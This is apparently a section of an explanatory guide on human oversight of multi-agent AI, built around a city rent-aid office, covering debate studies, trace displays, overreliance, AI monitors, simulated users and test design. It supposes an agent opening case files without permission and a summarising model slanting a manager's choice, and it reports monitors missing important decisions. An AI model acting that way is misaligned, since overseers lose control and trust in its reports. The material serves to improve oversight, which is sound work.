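Suppose the majority is right on 60% of disputed questions, and one of the two summaries contains the right answer on 80% of them. To improve on the majority, the person must pick the right summary in more than 75% of the cases where there is one. Someone who does so 70% of the time would lower accuracy on disputed questions from 60% to 56%. The method also can't help when all the agents make the same mistake, since there is no disagreement to summarise.

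The summaries themselves could influence the manager's choice. For example, a summary might give a full argument for 2,600 households and add only that "one agent prefers a lower figure". The manager would appear to make the choice, but the model that wrote the summary would already have largely determined it.

Experiments on AI debate suggest that people judge more accurately when they see a case for each side. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people judged questions about texts they couldn't see. They were more accurate when two AI debaters argued for different answers than when a single AI argued for one answer (called consultancy). Letting judges interact with the debaters didn't improve accuracy. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were usually right, so an office might accept those choices and send the others to someone who knows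 more.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studied people who already had an opinion. Debate corrected far more wrong beliefs than it overturned right ones. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate, and the office risks the same effect from a one-sided summary. The results for weaker AI judges were mixed, so developers should not use AI models in place of people when testing this kind of choice.

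Short summaries may still not work, despite those results. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites two 2022 papers by Parrish and colleagues in which one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. A pair of short summaries is closer to those experiments than to a full debate in which each side can answer the other.

An office can test its summaries before relying on them by having several models summarise the same dispute, switching the order of the two sides, and showing the versions to different people. If people's choices change with the model or the order, the summaries are influencing the result. Using past disputes with known answers would also show whether people choose correctly more often than the agents' majority does.

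In the study of collaborative disagreement, agents don't defend fixed sides but look together for the crux, the specific point their answers depend on. In the rent-aid dispute, the crux is whether every application comes from a different household. This approach helped less expert AI models, and it would be useful to test it with people.

A person can also run the debate without contributing to it. Chang (2024), in *SocraSynth*, compares a person questioning advanced models to a ten-year-old among Nobel laureates, and makes the person a moderator instead. The moderator chooses the topic and how combative the two agents should be. The combativeness setting starts at 0.9 and is divided by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals. The rebuttals continue for at most 12 rounds, until the setting falls to 0.1 or the arguments stop improving. The agents then make closing statements, and people make the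 final decision.

Moderating makes sense when the person has nothing to add to the arguments. It would be a mistake for the rent-aid manager, because the agents need the manager's knowledge of the duplicate applications. Chang also considers it extremely unlikely that two agents will agree on a false premise, but agents reinforced one another's false assumptions in most of the failed debates that Li, Duan and colleagues sorted by hand.

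### What the manager should tell the agents

The manager chooses whether to give reasons, when to speak, and whether to speak with authority. The best choices differ between the household count, which is a question of fact, and the order of priority, which is a question of value.

| Choice | Household count | Order of priority |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons or a bare verdict | Give a reason the agents can check: "One housing association files every application twice. Match the reference numbers." | Give the decision, and the reason for it, so that the agents can apply it to similar cases. |
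| When to speak | After each agent has recorded a count, but before they see one another's | After the agents have described the effects of each order, and before they start drafting the rule |
| Authority | Present the message as evidence, without calling the manager an expert | Identify the manager through the approval screen and make the decision binding |

An expert who gave only a figure for the household count might persuade the agents whether the figure was 1,900 or 2,600. If the expert also gave a reason, the agents could check it. They might find that a second association also files its applications twice, which would mean both the manager and the researcher were wrong. None of these experiments compares answers with and without a reason from the same person, so the advice to give reasons rests mainly on the fact that agents can check them. A useful experiment would give agents the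 same human answer with no reason, a sound reason or a faulty one, and measure how often they follow it in each case.

The manager can set the order of priority without persuading anyone, and should record it as a decision for the agents to work from. If the manager instead writes "I think families with children should come first" as a comment in the debate, the agents may treat it as one opinion among several. They might then compromise by alternating between the two groups, a policy that nobody with authority chose.

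Expertise also doesn't give someone the authority to decide here. In Bajaj and Tiganj's tests, models were most likely to follow an expert's wrong answer when the question was a moral one. A message saying that nine housing experts put families first might therefore sway the agents, even though those experts have no right to decide for the city.

The agents should still be free to challenge the facts behind a binding decision. Suppose the manager puts families first because "children always lose their school place after an eviction". If the researcher finds that most children keep their place, the agents should tell the manager, who can then reconsider. Until the manager does, the decision stands, and the agents shouldn't vote on it.

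The people affected may also want a say before the manager decides. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment with three ways for a person to take part in decisions about a budget. In the first, the person speaks in a discussion with four agents that play other people, while another agent writes the policy. In the second, an agent interviews the person and then speaks for them. In the third, a single AI interviews the person and writes the policy without discussion among agents. The researchers compare how satisfied people are and how fair they find the process. They predicted that both would be highest when people speak for themselves.

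Satisfaction and fairness are good measures for value questions, but people can be satisfied with a discussion that had no effect on the policy. If the city invites applicants to take part, it should also have the agents draft the policy without the applicants' contributions and compare the two drafts.

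## Showing people the agents' work so that they can judge it

The manager could correct the household count only because they happened to know a detail about one housing association. To catch most mistakes, the manager will depend on what the office's software shows. This may be the final draft, a summary, or the trace, which is the record of the agents' messages, steps and actions. In experiments, people who were shown plenty of this material still approved wrong work. One carefully redesigned display made people more confident but didn't help them catch more errors.

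### What a supervisor has to be able to do

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for effective supervision. Three concern noticing and understanding a problem, and two concern acting on it.

| Condition | How it could fail in the rent-aid office |
|---|---|
| The information is available | The manager receives only the draft, and the researcher's count of 1,900 stays in a log |
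| The supervisor detects it | The 1,900 appears once, deep in a long trace |
| The supervisor interprets it correctly | The manager sees 1,900 and takes it for a subtotal |
| The supervisor is able to act | The manager suspects double counting but has no authority to order a new count |
| An intervention is feasible | The council votes in an hour, and the whole budget already rests on 2,600 |

Researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law developed the conditions at a seminar, drawing on decades of work on automation in fields such as aviation. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four cases but did not test it in an experiment. In a hiring case, the framework showed that two people shared responsibility for supervision, so each might leave it to the other.

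If an organisation makes someone responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm, it creates what the researchers call an illusion of control. They also warn that supervising several interacting agents in real time may be impossible, because the agents' combined behaviour is hard to interpret. If so, an organisation would have to rely more on limits it sets in advance.

### Errors that people missed in a full trace

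*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, the prototype in which a user can edit the agents' plan and step in while the agents work.

In one study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the system could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. On the other tasks, one of nine pizza orders and five of ten recipe lists were wrong.

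Participants could read every step and look at the screenshots, so a lack of information does not explain most of these misses. Many found the text long and repetitive, and several looked at the trace only if something in the final answer seemed odd. An estimated ticket price was also easy to miss because it looked like any other price.

The researchers then built three shorter displays of finished work: a flowchart of the main steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a list of requirements and assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be right, such as using Friday's fares for a Friday train. An assumption is a choice the system made that affects the answer, such as assuming that the family will not bring guests.

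| Display | Wrong answers people caught | Right answers people accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each display had its own three tasks, and the list's may have been easier. People also spent about a third longer on the list. For some tasks, the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a correct response. Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the ranking.

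### Why a sensible process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows the steps in outline, where there are few mistakes. Looking up the prices, multiplying by four and comparing the totals is a good way to answer the aquarium question, but the answer is wrong because one of the prices was a guess.

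In the rent-aid office, a sensible step such as "add up the applications" hides the double count in the same way. A list could include the requirement "each household counts once" and the assumption "every application comes from a different household", which the manager knows is false.

One participant preferred the list because it also showed what the system had been unable to find, whereas the flowchart and summary gave an impression of confidence. But the list separates the facts from the account of how the system found them. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the summary.

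*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also supports listing assumptions. Cognitive forcing means making people think about a task before they can continue. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. The prompt about assumptions reduced overreliance more than the other prompts tested, without adding to people's mental effort. But participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful, so an office shouldn't choose a display just by asking staff which one they like.

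### Faster and surer, but no better at catching errors

For their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the trace. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, and half of the answers were wrong.

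| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of people's judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

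Participants made 48 judgements with each display, and two more were correct with the new display than with the ordinary trace. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The difference came from the right answers, of which they rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display. In terms of the earlier formula for a reviewer, the new display may have reduced the share of right answers spoiled, but it did not raise the share of errors caught.

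The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were clearly less sure than people who accepted a right one, so an office could send hesitant approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display, that difference disappeared, and low confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers. The result is based on only 11 missed errors per display, and its interval barely excludes zero, but it would be risky to ignore.

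The green ticks may be part of the cause, because the researchers wrote the annotations by hand to follow the system's own account, and a requirement that the system wrongly reported as met got a tick. Participants also tended to check the easy parts, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. They were free to use a browser and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday work.

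### Checks that could not have revealed the error

The number of checks a person makes is a poor predictor of whether they will find a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. Two of each person's programs were correct, two had a defect that the system's automatic checks caught, and two had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

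Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results, or 39%. The rate ranged from one in 12 to nine in 12, depending on the task. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far participants got in each case.

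| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Made a check related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. One program was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

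In the rent-aid office, adding up the applications again would be a generic check that gives 2,600 every time. A check aimed at the requirement would look for repeated reference numbers.

Participants fixed the defect in 65% of cases when they made a requirement-related check, compared with 6% (two of 31) when they did not. Part of this gap is probably due to skill, since better programmers are more likely to think of a good check. Giving a weaker reviewer the same check might therefore raise the fix rate by less than this gap. In five cases, people had evidence of the defect but misread it.

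After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but they recognised more of the defects. Practice may account for some of the improvement, because every participant received the feedback.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a program that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the actual drop may be much smaller.

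People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence ratings for telling whether they had fixed a defect. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. An office could therefore ask the manager "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" instead of "Are you sure?"

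Professionals take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Looking only at the result is not enough either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback on its visible output alone, and no task fully succeeded. People could see that something was wrong but not where, because many different faults in the code can produce the same output.

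### Advice from several AIs

The rent-aid manager faces a further difficulty because three agents support the wrong count. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people respond to advice from one, three or five AIs in *More Isn't Always Better*. Their 348 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their partner again. Each participant judged 50 cases of one type, giving an initial answer to each case before reading the advice and a final answer afterward.

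The advisers were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of questions about features such as age or education. The researchers selected trees that were each right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o then wrote a short explanation of each prediction based on the three features that influenced it most. Each tree made its predictions without input from the other trees or from GPT-4o.

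Before seeing advice, people were right about 64% of the time. On the income task, people with three advisers reached 73.7%, compared with 70.6% for those with one. On the dating task, the median was 68% with three advisers and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. Even with three advisers, the typical participant on the dating task did worse than a single tree would have done alone.

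Agreement within the panel had a large effect on whether people changed their minds. The table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of the three advisers.

| Task | Advisers' votes | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 21% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 42% |
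| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

Unanimous advice increased overreliance on all three tasks. On the income task, people gave up about four in five of their right answers when all three advisers were wrong. A dissenting adviser made people less willing to switch in general, so they also kept more of their wrong answers. Whether dissent helps depends on how often the majority is wrong. In this experiment, unanimous advisers were usually right, and following them did not lower overall accuracy.

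When one of five advisers dissented, people were less likely to switch their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the advice still improved accuracy on all three tasks. When the advisers split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy on any task. Confidence fell on the income and reoffending tasks, and some participants in the multi-adviser groups wrote that disagreement confused them. In a test with 88 of the participants, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational style did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

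Tsuchiya and Baba did not control when the advisers disagreed. The trees probably disagreed more often on harder cases, so the difficulty of the cases may explain some of the effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) removed this problem in an experiment with 240 people judging used-car prices. The AI assessed a car's photos and its specifications separately, then combined the two assessments. Its advice was right 75% of the time whether the two assessments agreed or not.

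People followed the advice more when they were shown that two assessments from parts of the same system agreed, even though agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Seeing that the assessments disagreed did not change their decisions. This is a serious objection to relying on visible dissent, though people may pay more attention to dissent from a separate adviser with its own argument.

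In the rent-aid office, a message that "three of three agents agree" would also seem like stronger evidence than it is. The screen should instead show each agent's answer from before the debate, with the reason for it.

### Weighing the remedies

**An initial human judgement.** If the manager writes down an answer before seeing the agents', a large difference between the two is a reason to look more closely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites evidence that forcing interventions, such as this one, reduce overreliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed. Everyone in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment answered before seeing the advice, but unanimous wrong advice still overturned most of their right answers on income and dating. Answering first was not enough to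 prevent this, and the experiment can't show whether it helped, because no group saw the advice straight away.

The manager can make a rough estimate first in a minute, whereas counting the households by hand would defeat the purpose of using agents. If last year's payments went to about 1,800 addresses, a count of 2,600 should look too high.

**Showing the agents' dissent** takes almost no extra work if the system already records their first answers, but the evidence on its effect is mixed. A manager who sees only the vote learns that there is a problem but not how to solve it. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict rather than each side's case. For the household count, one sentence on the main point of disagreement would be enough.

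**Showing evidence for each requirement** is the remedy with the best support, because it directs people to the kind of check that found defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. It can go wrong, as the green ticks show, so the screen should offer evidence that would look different if the requirement were not met, and let the manager judge whether it was. The evidence also has to be quick to use. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

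On a long task, another AI will probably have to prepare this evidence. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, developed a method that groups the entries in an agent's record by activity and links each one to its source. An AI monitor then uses the result to pick out decisions that a person should verify. The method improved most of the monitors' scores across eight models. But in a test on real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something the agent did, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure, so a manager who looks only at the decisions a monitor picks out would miss many that matter. The experiments did not test whether the monitors helped people supervise better.

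*Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting when agents proceed so that people have a chance to intervene, for example by stopping the agents before they carry out an important decision. If the manager finds the double count before the writer starts, only the count has to change, but a day later the income limit, the budget and the draft may all depend on it. A pause can also come before anyone has the facts to decide, and every pause takes up someone's attention.

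The proposal, published in November 2026, has not been tested. It is based on a review of 20 sources about slowing down software development, 12 of them from outside the academic literature. Most of the sources assume that people write the code themselves. Reichel and colleagues plan to compare pauses with continuous monitoring and with review after the work is done.

A pause gives the manager time to act, but it doesn't help the manager notice a problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. That doesn't show that making people wait would help, since finding and fixing a defect itself takes time. The office should therefore use a pause only when it has something specific for the manager to check.

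### A screen for the household count

The four remedies can fit on one screen, which the manager sees before the writer starts work.

| Part of the screen | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Manager's estimate, entered before the rest appears | "About 1,800" |
| Agents' answers before the debate | Researcher: 1,900. Critic: 2,600. Writer: 2,600. |
| What they disagree about | Whether every application comes from a different household |
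| Requirement | Each household counts once |
| Evidence | 700 applications repeat a reference number that appears earlier in the file, with a link to the totals by housing association |
| What nobody has checked | Whether a household that moved during the year has two reference numbers |
| Manager's decision | Accept a figure, order a new count or ask a question |

The entry on what nobody has checked matters because the researcher's 1,900 could also be wrong, and evidence against the other figure can make it look more certain than it is. Until the manager decides, the planner holds back the parts of the draft that use the count, and the agents keep working on the rest.

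## Testing whether human involvement helps

Nobody has tested the screen for the household count, and the studies behind it used other people, tasks and agents. The city can run its own test on last year's applications, for which it already knows the right answers:

1. Choose cases that the manager has not seen, and write down which comparison will decide the matter.
2. Run the agents up to the point where the manager would step in, and save a copy of their work.
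3. Continue from that copy with the manager and, separately, without.
4. Have someone score the results without knowing which version produced them.

### The versions to compare

The office needs to compare the version in which the manager works with the agents against four others. If that version does better, each comparison rules out a different explanation for the result.

| Version | Explanation it rules out |
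|---|---|
| Manager alone | The manager would have done as well without the agents |
| Agents alone | The agents would have done as well without the manager |
| Agents with extra computing | Another attempt would have helped as much |
| Agents with a stronger model in the manager's place | A better AI reviewer would have helped as much |

The manager-alone version needs its own randomly chosen cases, because the manager would remember any case they had already seen. The stronger model should get the same screen and powers as the manager.

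Researchers can easily mistake the benefit of extra attempts for a benefit of collaboration. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of agent teams. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single agent that answered once, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single agent got several attempts. In results from Choi and colleagues, for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote on five separate answers 74.7%.

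*PACE* therefore credits a gain only against a rival that had at least as many resources, such as tokens, money or time. If K agents debate for T rounds and read one another's latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. For three agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, k is 15. A fair rival to that debate gets 15 attempts.

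A fair comparison should count a person's time in dollars, since it can't be counted in tokens. If the manager spends ten minutes on a case at $36 an hour, and the agents then spend $1 revising their work, the version with extra computing instead of a manager should get $7. The result also depends on how the agents spend that money. In *EvoMAS* (2026), a single coding agent solved 33.6% of problems with 2.3 million tokens and solved no more when it continued to 29 million. Choosing the best of ten separate attempts raised this to 37.8%. The paper's own agent teams, running on a newer model, kept a lead of 7.7 points at an equal budget, so some gains remain in a fair comparison.

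A sixth version would be easy to run and informative. The manager writes down what the agents don't know, such as the housing association's duplicate applications, and the agents work from the note without the manager. If they do as well as they do with the manager present, the office needs the note more than the manager's review.

### What to record

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Final quality | Share of right answers, or blind ratings of the drafts |
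| Errors corrected | Answers that were wrong before the review and right after it |
| Right answers spoiled | Answers that were right before the review and wrong after it |
| Constraints kept | Whether each hand-off still states the stop, and which files the agents opened |
| Time | The manager's minutes, and the minutes the agents spent waiting |
| Confidence when wrong | The manager's rating for each wrong approval, compared with right approvals |

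The second and third measures give c and s in the earlier net-change formula. Clicks and keystrokes are a poor substitute for these measures. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading and thinking.

The office should also log who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) did this for a team of one person and several agents. In three experiments, the person noticed errors introduced by others in 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections, but almost never fixed them. A log of fixes alone would have left out almost all of this contribution.

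People may also change the task as they go. Several participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed their goals after seeing partial results, and the researchers adjusted their scoring to match. An office can record each change and score the result against both the original goal and the final one. Scoring against only one could count a useful change as an error or a lowered standard as a success.

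### Planting errors

If the manager finds 12 errors in a month, the office can't tell whether that is nearly all of them or a small fraction unless it knows how many there were. If the office plants 40 errors and the manager finds 14, the detection rate is 35%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%. The unaltered cases show how often the manager changes right answers to wrong ones.

The planted errors should copy mistakes the agents have actually made, such as counting an application twice, because invented ones may be easier to spot. They should also be rarer than in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where most programs had a defect. In interviews before that study, users said they checked less when they were rushed or when the AI had repeatedly done well. A manager who sees one error in 50 cases will probably catch a smaller share of errors than the experiment suggests.

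The office can also plant failures in the process, for example by deleting the stop status from a hand-off in a test copy of the system. A score for the final answer could miss the consequences. If the researcher opens the case files without permission and arrives at 1,900 households, the answer is right even though the researcher broke the privacy limit. MAC-Bench, described earlier, checks the agents' log for this reason.

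A wrong answer can also have a cause that isn't visible in the score. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A reviewer might catch those answers, but fixing the software would be better.

### Measuring the discussion itself

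In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (2026), Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues at Virginia Tech developed measures of the debate process for questions without a right answer. Agents stated a position from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in each round, and an AI judge scored their reasoning. To check the measures, the researchers instructed agents to misbehave in specific ways.

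| Measure | What raises it | Planted failure | Fall in the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Agents change position and give good reasons | Agents never change position | 81% |
| Responsiveness | Agents move towards the others' positions | Agents ignore one another | 79% |
| Even influence | No single agent draws the others to its position | One agent dominates | 83% |
| Balance | Agreement grows gradually, without swings | The group agrees almost at once | 76% |

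Each measure fell most under the failure it was meant to detect. For influence, the program counts how often others move towards each agent's earlier position, giving more weight to well-reasoned moves, and converts the counts into shares pₐ. With A agents,

asymmetry = 1 + (Σ pₐ ln pₐ) / ln A

Equal shares give 0, and one agent with all the influence gives 1. If the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, asymmetry is 0.42.

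People compared 60 pairs of debates on city planning and 60 pairs on politics. The average of the four measures matched their preference 70% to 75% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for checking for consensus. The raters' instructions to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence account for part of that success.

The researchers also tried exam questions with known answers. When most agents started out wrong, debates with high process scores recovered the right answer in 74% of cases and those with low scores in 40%. This difference is also partly built into the scoring, because a group can't recover unless agents change their answers, and engagement counts those changes.

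An office should use these measures to find problems, not as targets, because responsiveness goes up even when the researcher gives up 1,900 for the majority's 2,600. The measures are also based on the assumption that everyone should have equal influence, whereas the manager is supposed to dominate on the order of priority. Pitre and colleagues leave such hierarchies to future work.

### Models that stand in for people

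Trials with real managers are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a human proxy, an AI model that plays the person, as in the work on HILA. With a proxy, they can test whether questions reach the right screen, whether the agents wait for an answer, and whether they use it. They can also run hundreds of cases to find designs worth testing on people.

Results from tests with simulated users don't reliably carry over to real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of simulated customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with the 31 simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it did with people, because they gave more information at once and complained less.

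In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for American speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points). A city that tested its application form on simulated applicants could therefore overlook the people its fairness rule is meant to protect.

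Proxies may also be too good at spotting errors. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real replies in recorded chats with simulated ones. When an AI assistant challenged something the user had said, real users pushed back about as often when the assistant was wrong (24%) as when it was right (19%). The main simulator pushed back 49% of the time when the assistant was wrong and 21% when it was right. An AI judge decided who was right, so these figures are approximate. A proxy manager that behaved this way would catch errors that a real manager would accept, so the test would overstate the value of review.

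Simulated users that sound human may still be poor substitutes for real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators could not reliably tell simulated users of coding agents from real ones. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of failure in simulated users, such as dropping a requirement or approving broken work. Three earlier sets of quality checks detected only five or six of the ten, and gave higher combined scores to the simulators that approved broken work.

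*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) proposes three better checks. A proxy should reproduce what the real person did, still do so when the conversation is reworded, and change its response as that person would when the agent acts differently. An office could test a manager's proxy on the manager's past decisions.

Even a proxy that passes doesn't get tired by the 400th letter unless someone programs it to, and it rarely changes its goal halfway through. It also can't lose its job and doesn't have to answer to applicants. Volunteers in an experiment don't face those consequences either, so the last trial should use the office's own staff on real work, with a second check before any decision takes effect. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest comparing designs broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

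### How many cases and people

Suppose the agents are right in 85% of cases, and the office wants to know whether the manager raises this to 90%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. With separate cases in each version, the formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

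where p₁ = 0.85, p₂ = 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.875. The top of the fraction is (0.917 + 0.393)² = 1.715, and the bottom is 0.0025, so n is about 686 cases in each version. For a rise to only 87.5%, n is about 2,980.

Recording the agents' answer before the manager reviews it greatly reduces the number of cases the test needs, because each case serves as its own comparison. If the manager changes 7% of all answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, the test needs about 280 cases in total, by the standard calculation for paired results.

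These numbers assume independent cases. If one person judges many, their results tend to resemble one another, because a careful reviewer is careful throughout. The required number then rises by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With 20 cases each and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 686 cases become about 1,340, or 67 people. Piling more cases on each person helps less and less. With this ρ, fewer than 35 people could never supply the equivalent of 686 independent cases. The same correction can shrink a large dataset drastically. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in AI judgements, 8,387 scores that shared test items counted as only about 870.

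A city with one manager can avoid this problem by testing only whether that manager helps. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, written for radiology, distinguishes conclusions about particular readers from conclusions about readers in general, and recommends at least four readers for general conclusions. The city's test can work with one manager if that manager reviews enough cases, but the result provides little evidence about whether a successor would help.

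A 12-person study can show that a problem exists and how it arises. The aquarium task, for example, showed that people miss errors in a full trace, and participants' comments explained why. Such a study can also find confusing wording and suggest errors to plant. It usually can't rank two designs or show that they work equally well. The interval around the accuracy estimate from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues runs from a moderate loss to a large gain. Even with 12 people in each of two groups, *It makes you think* (2025) had only a 47% chance of detecting a large effect, and would have needed about 26 per group for an 80% chance.

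Detecting small effects can require hundreds of people, and excluding some of them can distort the comparison. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) needed 340 participants and excluded 209 of the 551 recruited for one study. Most of those who failed its attention checks came from the group working without AI. The people left in that group may have been unusually attentive, which would make the AI look less helpful than it was.

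### Questions without a right answer

There is no answer key for checking whether the manager improved the order of priority for rent aid. The office can still compare drafts made with and without the manager in three ways, though none of them proves that a policy is right.

Several people who don't know where each draft came from check it clause by clause against the stated, ranked principles and note the passage behind each judgement. If they often disagree about a principle, it is too vague to test. This check measures only how faithfully a draft follows the principles, so a draft can pass while following a bad one.

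To check whether a draft covers the groups it could affect, the office lists those groups before anyone sees the draft. The list includes tenants without internet access and speakers of languages with fewer than ten applicant households. Reviewers then check whether the draft addresses each group. Mentioning a group shouldn't count as addressing it. Test applicants also try to complete the form by phone or on paper. The list needs input from applicants, since staff may not know whom they have left out.

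To measure whether applicants accept the procedure, the office asks them whether they had a fair chance to be heard, understood the reasons and could appeal. It should ask once before they learn the outcome and again afterwards, and report refused applicants' answers separately, because people who received money have an obvious reason to approve.

Agents' own satisfaction is not a reliable way to judge a team. Pitre and colleagues measured "group welfare" as the change in how satisfied agents said they were with the group's position. Teams running on a single model scored higher on this than mixed teams (0.56 versus 0.35) but lower on balance (0.12 versus 0.20). An office that chose the team with the highest satisfaction score could therefore end up with the one whose agents had the least to disagree about.
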